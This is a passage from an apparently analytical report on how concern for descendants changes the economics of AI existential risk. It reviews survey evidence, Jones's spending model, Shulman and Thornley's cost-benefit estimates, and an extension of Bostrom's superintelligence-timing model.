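The wish to leave a legacy may even be a better predictor of what people say they would do than concern for later generations is. Syropoulos and colleagues asked another 1,535 people whether they would sign up for a longtermist newsletter, enter a draw for a book about longtermism, or commit 10% of their income to charities that protect the future. Legacy concerns predicted willingness to do these things with a standardised coefficient of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for concern for later generations.

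This gives some support to Altshuler's suggestion that people want humanity to continue partly so that something of themselves survives. But the studies measured both attitudes at the same time, so they can't show that either causes the other. A generous person might simply want to help later generations and also hope to be remembered for it.

### Wanting future people to live well, or to exist

Programme B saves people who will be alive in 25 years whatever the government does. When people place the tenth generation in a moral circle, they are deciding how much its members would matter if they existed. Both answers are evidence of conditional concern, as is the campaign for safer nuclear waste casks, but not of concern for humanity's continuation.

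The 2026 survey does not clearly make this distinction. Law and colleagues describe the point where concern reaches zero as the point where people stop feeling responsible for later people's "existence or quality of life". Someone could easily feel responsible for later people's quality of life without feeling responsible for whether they exist.

The first main study by Syropoulos and colleagues comes closer to measuring concern for continuation. In it, 903 people rated statements about extinction, including one that extinction would be bad because it would prevent future people from having positive lives. People with more concern for later generations agreed more with such statements. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.39, so differences in one attitude account for only 12% to 15% of the differences in the other.

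Even this weak correlation may exaggerate the connection, because one of the seven statements used to measure concern for later generations is about reducing the risk of extinction. The correlation fits the idea that wanting future people to live well and wanting them to exist are separate attitudes, though imprecise measurement could explain some of its weakness. It doesn't measure how many people want humanity to continue, or how much they would give up for it.

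None of these studies tests Scheffler's afterlife conjecture, because none asks people to imagine that humanity is about to end and then rate how worthwhile their own activities seem. *Focused on the Future or Preoccupied by the Present* examines "afterlife beliefs", but it tests whether they help predict concern for future generations.

Researchers could answer Hiller's call for social science with a direct test that randomly assigns people to read one of two stories. In one, no more children will ever be born, but everyone now alive will be well looked after. In the other, the news is equally gloomy but does not affect humanity's future. The second story is a control, since any bad news might make people feel listless. Researchers could then ask participants how worthwhile their jobs, hobbies and friendships would seem.

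If Scheffler is right, the story about infertility should lower the ratings more. Wolf's view implies that a nurse would regain confidence in her work after the first shock, but a single questionnaire would miss that recovery. A second questionnaire a month later would still record only how people imagine they would cope.

### What people do for later generations

Most of these answers didn't require people to give anything up. In the study of legacies, 63% of the 1,535 participants identified as longtermists after reading a short description of longtermism. Hardly any of them can have meant that they would make large sacrifices now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction.

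Support for political action is also widespread. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025) report eight studies with 6,464 participants, in which both Democrats and Republicans supported institutions and policies to protect future generations. People greatly underestimated how many others agreed with them, and learning the truth increased their own support. A second group of participants in the 2026 survey made a similar error, guessing that other Americans' concern ended after 21 generations instead of 28. Law and Syropoulos suggest in The Conversation (2026) that people may stay quiet because they think their concern is unusual. If so, a lack of public pressure doesn't prove that people are unconcerned, though approving of an institution is much easier than paying for it.

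It is also uncertain how far these American findings apply elsewhere. Law and colleagues mention that Hungary, Wales and Israel have set up official bodies to represent future people, but they leave open whether attitudes there differ. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017) surveyed a representative sample of nearly 10,000 British adults about policies to save lives and protect the environment across generations. Their sample was far larger and better than those from Prolific, but they asked different questions. Given Frederick's results, comparing two countries would be unwise unless the same questions were used in both.

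Experiments with real payoffs come closer to measuring what people will give up. Law and colleagues report, from a review of earlier work, that people tend to prefer smaller benefits for present players over larger benefits for later ones. But the "generations" in some of these games are successive rounds of play, so the later players are strangers who are already alive. Bequests involve much larger sums, but most of the money goes to heirs who are already alive.

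In their last study, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 1,197 people to raise money for a charity called the Long-Term Future Fund. The task was to search pages of two-digit numbers for those with an odd first digit and an even second digit. Each page they completed earned the fund between 10 and 30 cents, and they could stop after any page.

People who reported high concern for every generation completed 3.25 pages on average, compared with 2.08 for everyone else. Stated concern thus predicted some real effort, but it explained only about 4% of the variation between people, and 3.25 pages can't have earned the charity more than a dollar. The researchers had told participants that the charity safeguards humanity's long-term future and protects future generations, so even people who completed more pages may have cared only that later people live well.

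## How much more spending on AI risk concern for descendants would justify

Governments spend large sums on keeping people alive. To decide how much to spend, they need some idea of what a lower risk of death is worth.

### The value of a statistical life

American and European agencies use a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

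Shulman and Thornley explain that economists sometimes estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. Economists also look at people's behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

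The $10 million figure describes only how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. A grandmother's smoke alarm is some evidence of how much she wants to go on living, but not of how much she wants great-grandchildren. Because the figure leaves out concern for descendants, it is a useful starting point, and we can add it up for everyone now alive and then see how much that concern adds.

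### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values an average American life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he sees little sign that 4% was the right amount.

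How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between ordinary consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. The best share to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here δ is the risk, v is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. This η is not the η of the Ramsey formula.

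To see where the equation comes from, suppose people spend a share s of their income and raise that spending by 1%. They give up 1% of s in consumption. The risk falls by η% of δ, and removing risk is worth v times their consumption, which is 1 − s of their income. At the best level of spending, the cost of the extra 1% equals its benefit.

Jones gives an example with deliberately low numbers. Average consumption in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes that the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which means people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

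But η isn't fixed, because the risk responds differently at different levels of spending. Jones's full model therefore uses a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α is how effective the spending is. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%.

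With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of a 1% risk. He also ran ten million simulations in which the risk, the effectiveness of spending and several other numbers varied. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% in 65% of them. None of these figures gives any weight to future generations.

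### Adding future generations

To include them, Jones adds a term W_F to the value of the typical person's remaining life. He calculates it as

W_F = N_F × V_F

V_F is the value of one future person's life, and N_F is the effective number of future people divided by the number alive today. He sets V_F at twice the value of the typical living person's remaining life, because the typical living person is about 40, while a future person has a whole life ahead. He thinks this is cautious, since future people may be richer and live longer.

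The only nonzero value he tries for N_F is 1, which counts the future as much as one extra population the size of today's. This raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion in which the best level is zero falls from 33% to 15%. Raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, with no weight on the future, gives a similar average of 20.7%. Someone who cares about descendants and thinks the risk is small may therefore want to spend about as much as someone who cares only about living people and thinks the risk is large.

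Klement, who writes an investment newsletter, reports the 29.5% as what we should spend if we value the lives of our children and grandchildren. He reports the number correctly, but the description is his own. Jones doesn't say which future people he has in mind, and children who are already alive belong in the baseline. An N_F of 1 fits a view on which concern halves with each generation, since all later generations together then matter as much as the present one. It also fits giving full weight to the next generation and none to any after it.

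*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a planner who acts for humanity over the long run, and finds that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify substantial spending on AI safety. Jones's result is more surprising because he reaches a similar conclusion from self-interest alone.

### Doubts about the model

The 15.8% figure seems too high even on Jones's own assumptions. He values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. He appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up. If we count the cost of all ten years, his equation gives zero spending in the baseline.

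Even so, Jones concludes more modestly in slides for the paper that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify. Ten years of that would cost each American about $3,000. With each life valued at $10 million, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. That reduction is plausible if some safety measures are much cheaper than his baseline assumes. This calculation doesn't depend on any concern for descendants.

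Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, questions what Jones is measuring, noting that he has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of the losses of each individual life. She compares this with US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also cause extinction. She puts that spending at a generous $3 billion and estimates that it lowered the chance of an impact fatal to Americans by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. If that spending was the right amount, an American life is worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for the same ten-year horizon.

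If Americans valued humanity's continuation on top of their own lives, we might expect them to pay more per life to prevent extinction than to prevent road deaths. Chevalier's estimate gives no sign of this, but it also doesn't show that people think extinction matters less than the sum of individual deaths. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be one of NASA's top priorities. She suggests that people find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. Governments also have a reason to let others pay, since a country that deflects an asteroid or funds AI safety research protects everyone else for free.

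Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, raises the same question about extinction and also doubts the estimates of risk. These come largely from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers may depend on how the question is worded. He also doubts that we can separate spending on safety from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also slow AI down. Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, goes further, saying that drastically slowing AI is the only way we know to reduce the risk. If he is right, the main loss from pursuing safety would be the benefits of AI that people miss out on, and a research budget includes little of that loss.

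### What governments could do with less money

Shulman and Thornley ask whether particular measures are worth their cost. Their list includes better protective equipment and vaccines against pandemics, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

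Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest official value. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounted by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

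These assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. If the fall in risk is 0.5 points, which they consider a better estimate, the benefits are more than five times the cost. If they also use the Transportation Department's main figure for the value of a life and discount by 3% a year, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of measures would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If GDP is $30 trillion, that is 1.3% of one year's GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's estimate is over twenty times as large, though it covers several risks at once and they haven't defended it in detail. The case for spending based on benefits to living people depends heavily on whether such cheap opportunities exist.

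Two calculations that count only living people can differ by more than any moderate concern for descendants would add. Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for AI over the decade. Jones's figure is 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year, over three hundred times as much per year. Some of the difference arises because Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of known projects, while Jones asks how much safety would be worth buying.

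### Stakes and spending

The table shows how much different weights for later generations would raise the stakes and the best level of spending under Jones's baseline. Only 15.8% and 29.5% are his own results. The other shares come from solving his equation with the total weights of the moderate views described earlier and with two longtermist estimates of the future population. The last column gives the total cost over all ten years.

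| Weight of later generations | Stakes, compared with living people only | Share of GDP a year, Jones's method | Share of GDP a year, full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.8% | 0% |
| Falls by 1.5% a year, and a new life counts a tenth as much as one saved | 1.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Halves with each generation | 3.7 | 29.5% | 5% |
| Falls by 1.5% a year | 5.8 | 34% | 10% |
| Full for three generations, then none | 9 | 38% | 15% |
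| Falls by 0.1% a year | 89 | 60% | 38% |
| Equal for 100 trillion people | 34,000 | 93% | 84% |
| Equal for 10²⁴ lives | Over 300 trillion | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

(Jones describes his own case as a tripling of the stakes. His 29.5% corresponds to a slightly larger increase, because living people will have used up ten years of their lives by the time the risk arrives.)

Most moderate views multiply the stakes by less than ten. Giving equal weight to 100 trillion people multiplies them by tens of thousands, and using Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate multiplies them by hundreds of trillions. Concern for a few generations is therefore much closer to a present-person view than to a longtermist one. Discounting at 0.1% a year falls in between.

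On Jones's method, the stakes rise 34,000-fold from the top row to 100 trillion people, but spending rises only about sixfold. It can't rise much further because a country can't spend more than its whole income on safety.

Diminishing returns also limit how much more spending concern for descendants would justify. In Jones's baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Spending 29.5% lowers it to 0.56%, and spending 93% brings it close to 0.5%, the minimum that no amount of spending can get below.

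Shulman and Thornley give another reason for diminishing returns: each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, reducing the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. A system for detecting new pathogens would halve the second chance and, on its own, reduce the total risk by the same amount. But if the detection system already exists, safer laboratories reduce the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

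In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley conclude that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism. The best measures for preventing extinction also save many living people, so governments that followed the analysis would already pay for them. This seems right about the size of the risk, but a longtermist may still care a great deal about the risk that remains, since so many future lives depend on it.

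This is why Shulman and Thornley think following the longtermist argument would require more than voters would accept. A government that followed it could pay scientists large salaries to leave mildly dangerous fields, or build underground colonies whose residents had to stay cut off from the world. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport, and its caution about new technology might delay cures for diseases. Voters left with 7% of their income would soon replace it.

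Actual spending is so low that these differences hardly matter yet. *Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times article republished by the Indian newspaper DT Next, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. Jones's modest figure of $100 billion a year would be almost a thousand times as much. Someone who cares only about people alive today and a convinced longtermist could both support a large increase.

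With moderate concern for descendants, a measure could be less effective and still be worth its cost. If later generations get no weight, the $100 billion a year would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.03 points. If concern halves with each generation, less than 0.01 points is enough. This difference could determine whether a government funds a research programme with uncertain prospects, but it would rarely matter for basic safety testing, which is cheap and useful.

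### Spending that mainly benefits later people

The multipliers in the table assume that the catastrophe kills everyone alive. Lashkari also considers disasters that don't end in death, such as the concentration of economic and political power. Suppose permanent disempowerment took away a tenth of the value of living people's remaining lives and half the value of every later life. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, counting later generations would multiply the stakes by about 25, compared with 5.8 for extinction. This result requires only conditional concern.

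Concern for descendants also makes a large difference to the case for refuges, which are well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an analysis that counts only living people's safety. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods.

They suggest that governments could justify spending on refuges by counting what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. There are precedents for this. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do.

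Economists often leave such payments out, because someone who cares about other people cares about their costs as well as their benefits, and the two can cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that this objection doesn't apply to refuges, since future generations won't have to pay for the ones we build.

If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough for extensive refuges. Moderate concern for descendants could easily justify that. Suppose a woman values her own life at $10 million, and all later generations together matter as much to her as her own life. Her $5 is well spent if it lowers the risk of losing those generations by 1 in 2 million. If they matter only a tenth as much to her, the reduction has to be 1 in 200,000.

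It is less clear whether many people would pay. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. This share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. The respondents didn't have to spend any money, but their answers suggest that some people's concern for the future depends on whether anyone has asked them to think about it.

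Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to openly ask citizens to pay more, and to accept the result. Longtermists can try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay $10 a year instead of $5, but they shouldn't privately lobby the government to spend $500 of each citizen's money on something that citizen would pay $5 for.

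## How much AI risk is acceptable once descendants count

Jones treats safety as something people buy with money. People can also reduce the risk by delaying advanced AI, but if that AI would cure fatal diseases, some people will die of them in the meantime. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that AI kills everyone. He wrote some of the founding papers of longtermism, but here he counts only people who already exist, so the paper is a good test of how much difference concern for descendants makes.

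He uses "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI far more capable than people, though he declines to define it exactly. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, not to Russian roulette.

### Forty years or 1,400

People now alive can expect to live about another 40 years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

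In his simplest model, we either launch superintelligence now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, or never launch it. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33%.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, given his assumptions. He chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to answer opponents of AI who claim or imply that even much smaller risks would lower life expectancy. He writes in the paper that the analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

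His later models ask when to launch. Suppose the risk falls steadily as researchers learn more about safety. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of the people alive today die before it. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that people now alive should wait until the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, p* is about 19%, and the best delay is eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay is about nine years, and the risk is still 32% at launch.

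Giving less weight to later years of life usually lengthens the delay, while assuming that life will be much better after the launch shortens it. In his more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. If so, it is often best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

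### Care for relatives already alive

Bostrom considers whether love for relatives would change these results. An old man might gain most from an early launch but prefer a later one for the sake of his grandchildren, who have more time to wait. Young people, however, may want an earlier launch for the sake of their parents and grandparents. Bostrom concludes that the overall effect might be "roughly a wash".

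An example shows that this is a reasonable guess, though the two sides need not balance exactly. Suppose we can launch now at a risk of 20%, or in 20 years at a risk of about 2%. A 78-year-old grandmother has about a 10% chance of living another 20 years, and her ten-year-old granddaughter has a 99% chance. Launching now gives each of them an 80% chance of a very long life. Waiting cuts the grandmother's chance to about 10% and raises the granddaughter's to about 97%.

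The grandmother would therefore prefer to wait only if she valued her granddaughter's survival more than about four times as much as her own. The girl would prefer to launch now if she valued her grandmother's survival more than about a quarter as much as her own. If each cared about the other as much as about herself, both would choose to launch now. But many grandmothers would refuse to endanger a child for their own benefit, which favors waiting.

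Unborn descendants have no such interest in an early launch. A great-grandson who would be born in 2060 isn't waiting for a cure now, and he loses nothing if the launch takes place in 2050 instead of 2030. If the delay makes the launch safer, he is more likely to be born, so concern for him favours delay.

Bostrom deliberately leaves possible future generations out of his analysis. He mentions in a footnote that people may have preferences about them, but he leaves any analysis that counts those generations themselves for later work. On LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk.

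The people who want humanity to continue are alive now. As a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out, a view that counts only existing people can still give weight to their goals, which may include humanity's survival. A present-person view can accept this if it counts events after people's deaths.

### Adding humanity's continuation to the model

The following extension of Bostrom's simplest model is this report's own calculation. Let K be the number of years of life that an average living person would give up for humanity's continuation. Assume for now that humanity will certainly continue if nobody launches superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 40 + K, a successful launch is worth 1,400 + K, and a failed one is worth nothing. The highest acceptable risk is

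x = 1 − (40 + K)/(1,400 + K)

This equals 1,360/(1,400 + K), the number of years a successful launch would add divided by everything a failed launch would destroy.

| K | Rise in humanity's chance of survival worth dying for today | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success means 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 97% | 33% |
| 40 | 100 percentage points | 94% | 20% |
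| 1,000 | 4 points | 57% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 12% | 0.2% |

Nobody with an ordinary lifespan has 1,000 years to give up, so it helps to think about risks. A woman with 40 years left and a K of 1,000 would die today to raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to 94%. If she had 1,400 years left, she would give up 1,000 of them to prevent humanity from ending with her. Some people might do this, but most of us expect far less of one another. Someone who would give up ten years so that births could resume in an infertile world has shown only that her K is at least ten, which lowers the limit from 97% to 96%.

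We can also translate the moderate views described earlier into values of K. Suppose a full life lasts 80 years and a year of a new life matters as much as a year of ours, apart from any discount for distance. If concern halves with each generation, K is 80 and the limit is 92%. The limit is 88% at a discount rate of 1.5% a year, 83% if three generations get full weight and later ones get none, and 34% at a discount rate of 0.1% a year. Counting 100 trillion future people equally makes K about a million and lowers the limit to roughly 0.1%. Someone who is attached to humanity but whose concern levels off after a few centuries would have a K far below a million.

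Moderate concern makes little difference here because the model counts all 1,360 extra years at full weight. Few people seem to value their lives that way. Bostrom observes that hardly anyone would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. At the 3% discount rate he uses in several of his models, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. If life after the launch is longer but no better, the highest acceptable risk for someone who cares about nobody else is 44%. If humanity's continuation matters to her as much as the rest of her ordinary life, the limit falls to 28%. Without discounting, the same degree of concern lowers it only from 97% to 94%.

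### How large K is likely to be

Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* disagreed about how much people care whether humanity continues. Oliver Habryka predicted that practically any politician would call it extremely catastrophic if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Another commenter replied that almost every measure he could think of suggested that people lack strong concern for humanity's long-term future. His examples included that people are having fewer children and that emissions keep rising after decades of climate debate.

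Falling birth rates are weak evidence on this point. A couple who stop at one child know that other people are having children, so their decision doesn't show that they wouldn't care if nobody did. Emissions are better evidence, because people who cared strongly about later generations would presumably accept higher fuel prices. But emissions show only that K is limited, and Habryka's prediction requires only that K is well above zero. A K of 100 would fit both observations and put the limit at about 91%.

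The extension also assumes that K is the same whether or not AI succeeds, but later people would presumably benefit from the new medicine too. Suppose a successful launch made their lives 35 times as long, as it would ours, and left their number unchanged. Someone who values later lives by their length would then value a successful launch 35 times as much as never launching, and the limit on acceptable risk would be 97% whatever the value of K.

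If the only options were to launch superintelligence now or never, concern for descendants' well-being could favour a very dangerous launch. Only the wish for humanity to continue lowers the acceptable risk, and longer lifespans don't strengthen that wish. Descendants would gain most if people waited until the launch was safe, but the simple model leaves out that option.

### Other catastrophes

Humanity might also die out without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that an AI with the right goals could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Let q be the chance that humanity continues without it. Suppose a successful launch would remove every other danger, and that those dangers would strike only after everyone now alive had died. The limit becomes

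x = 1 − (40 + qK)/(1,400 + K)

If q is 80%, the limit rises from 57% to 65% for a K of 1,000, and from 12% to 29% for a K of 10,000. As K grows, the limit approaches 20%, the risk that AI would remove. Someone who cared only about humanity's continuation would therefore launch AI only if it were less dangerous than the dangers it removed, taken together. If AI left those dangers in place, the limit for a K of 10,000 would be 14% instead of 29%.

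A 20% risk spread over several centuries is no reason to hurry, though, because only the risk during a delay counts against waiting to launch. At the yearly extinction risk of 0.1% that Stern used, the risk over ten years is about 1%. A ten-year delay would therefore improve humanity's chances if it reduced the risk from AI by more than one percentage point.

Permanent disempowerment needs separate treatment because Bostrom measures only the risk of extinction. He says that, on his assumptions, even a 100% chance that a superintelligence has the wrong goals could plausibly be tolerable, since such an AI might not kill everyone. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that some outcomes are worse than death, and feared that a powerful few might direct the AI and keep everyone else in servitude forever.

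Counting later generations lowers the acceptable risk of even mild disempowerment. Suppose disempowerment leaves living people with their ordinary 40 years but destroys half the value they place on humanity's future. If they place no value on that future (K = 0), they lose nothing compared with never launching, so they should accept almost any probability of disempowerment, much as Bostrom says. The highest probability they should accept is 73% if K is 1,000 and 21% if K is 10,000.

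### How long to wait

If people can choose when to launch, their concern for humanity's continuation affects the best delay. The table covers the case in which the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Its figures are also this report's own, calculated by adding K to Bostrom's formula for life expectancy and again assuming that humanity faces no other danger.

| K | Best delay | Risk at launch | Life expectancy of people now alive |
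|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | 19% | 1,120 years |
| 40 | 11 months | 18% | 1,120 years |
| 1,000 | 5½ years | 11% | 1,090 years |
| 10,000 | 24 years | 1.6% | 780 years |

With a K of 40, people would wait only three months longer to launch than if they cared about nobody after them. With a K of 1,000, they would wait almost five years longer and give up about 3% of their life expectancy. Someone with a K of 10,000 would accept a 12% risk if the only alternative were never to launch, but if she could wait, she would do so until the risk was below 2%.

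A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* instead asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a fixed share of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same case, giving up 10% lengthens the delay from eight months to 11 years. People willing to give up half would wait at least 28 years in every case he took from Bostrom's main table.

He calls his method crude, and it probably exaggerates the delay. People who would give up 10% of their lives to save humanity wouldn't necessarily give up 10% for a small improvement in its chances. His calculation has them give up the full 10% however little it improves safety, even when safety research is making no progress. But he is right that Bostrom's dates are sensitive to concern for the future, if that concern is strong.

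The same commenter suspected that nobody would ever reach the launch date. If the best plan today is to wait three years, he argued, people who repeat the calculation next year will decide to wait three more. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's basic timing model, where the best time to launch is when the risk reaches p*. After a year of progress, people have only two years left to wait.

Bostrom mentions a more realistic danger. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait for decades, and the next group may then do the same. That could be bad for descendants too, since an endless delay would deprive them of the new medicine. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, as he notes, but it could also prevent a delay that everyone needed.

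### A 97% risk and the certain death of 97%

Another argument on LessWrong starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The commenter imagines killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find this abhorrent, but in the simple model it is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years.

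He adds that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about later generations. If 97% of a population of eight billion died, the 240 million survivors could have children, whereas nobody would survive if the gamble failed. He concludes that only people who would accept the killing, or who care only about themselves, should accept the gamble.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. Some people care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances, and the killing would leave a few people with enormous lifespans and the rest with nothing.

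Both replies identify real differences, but the one about technological progress is weak when the risk is so high. If a company switched on a machine it knew had a 97% chance of killing everyone, we would hardly say it had merely allowed progress to continue. The point about equality is stronger, since people would often rather share a danger than choose victims.

Concern for descendants explains why the gamble is worse than the killing, but not why the killing is wrong. The survivors would carry humanity on, so K would not be lost, and average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. On these numbers, the killing is slightly better than never launching, whatever the value of K. We reject it because we think it is wrong to kill people to benefit others, and neither Bostrom's simple model nor the extension includes such a limit. So even if K is low, a dangerous launch may still be unacceptable.

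### Preferences and consent

Haggstrom thinks the paper's focus on well-being misses what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. He cares about future generations and complains that the analysis leaves this concern out of its scope.

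People may refuse such a risk for reasons other than concern for descendants. They may not want to live to 1,000, may not believe that AI could make it possible, or may be afraid of dying soon. In the simple model, a person who placed full value on all 1,400 years would need a K of about 135,000 to refuse any risk above 1%. Someone who wanted only 20 extra years would need a K of about 1,940. Most people who would refuse a 1% risk would probably do so mainly because they give little weight to the extra centuries.

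Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to reply that these people are confused and would accept a large risk if they thought clearly. He doesn't object to all paternalism, but he does object to offering people radical life extension in exchange for a 95% chance that everyone dies. He wants a worldwide majority to consent first, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. He admits that requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a complete ban.

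In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar objection by returning to the analogy of the surgical patient. The patient makes the final decision, but working out what the operation would involve still helps. He thinks the same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide, and he expects that the actual decision process won't be ideal or fully legitimate.

This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison with surgery leaves out people who don't consent. A patient risks only her own life, and if she dies, her children can still have children. A failed launch would kill everyone, including those who had refused it, and end every family line. A man with a K of zero may think a 50% risk is well worth taking, but his neighbour with a K of 10,000 can't keep her descendants out of it.
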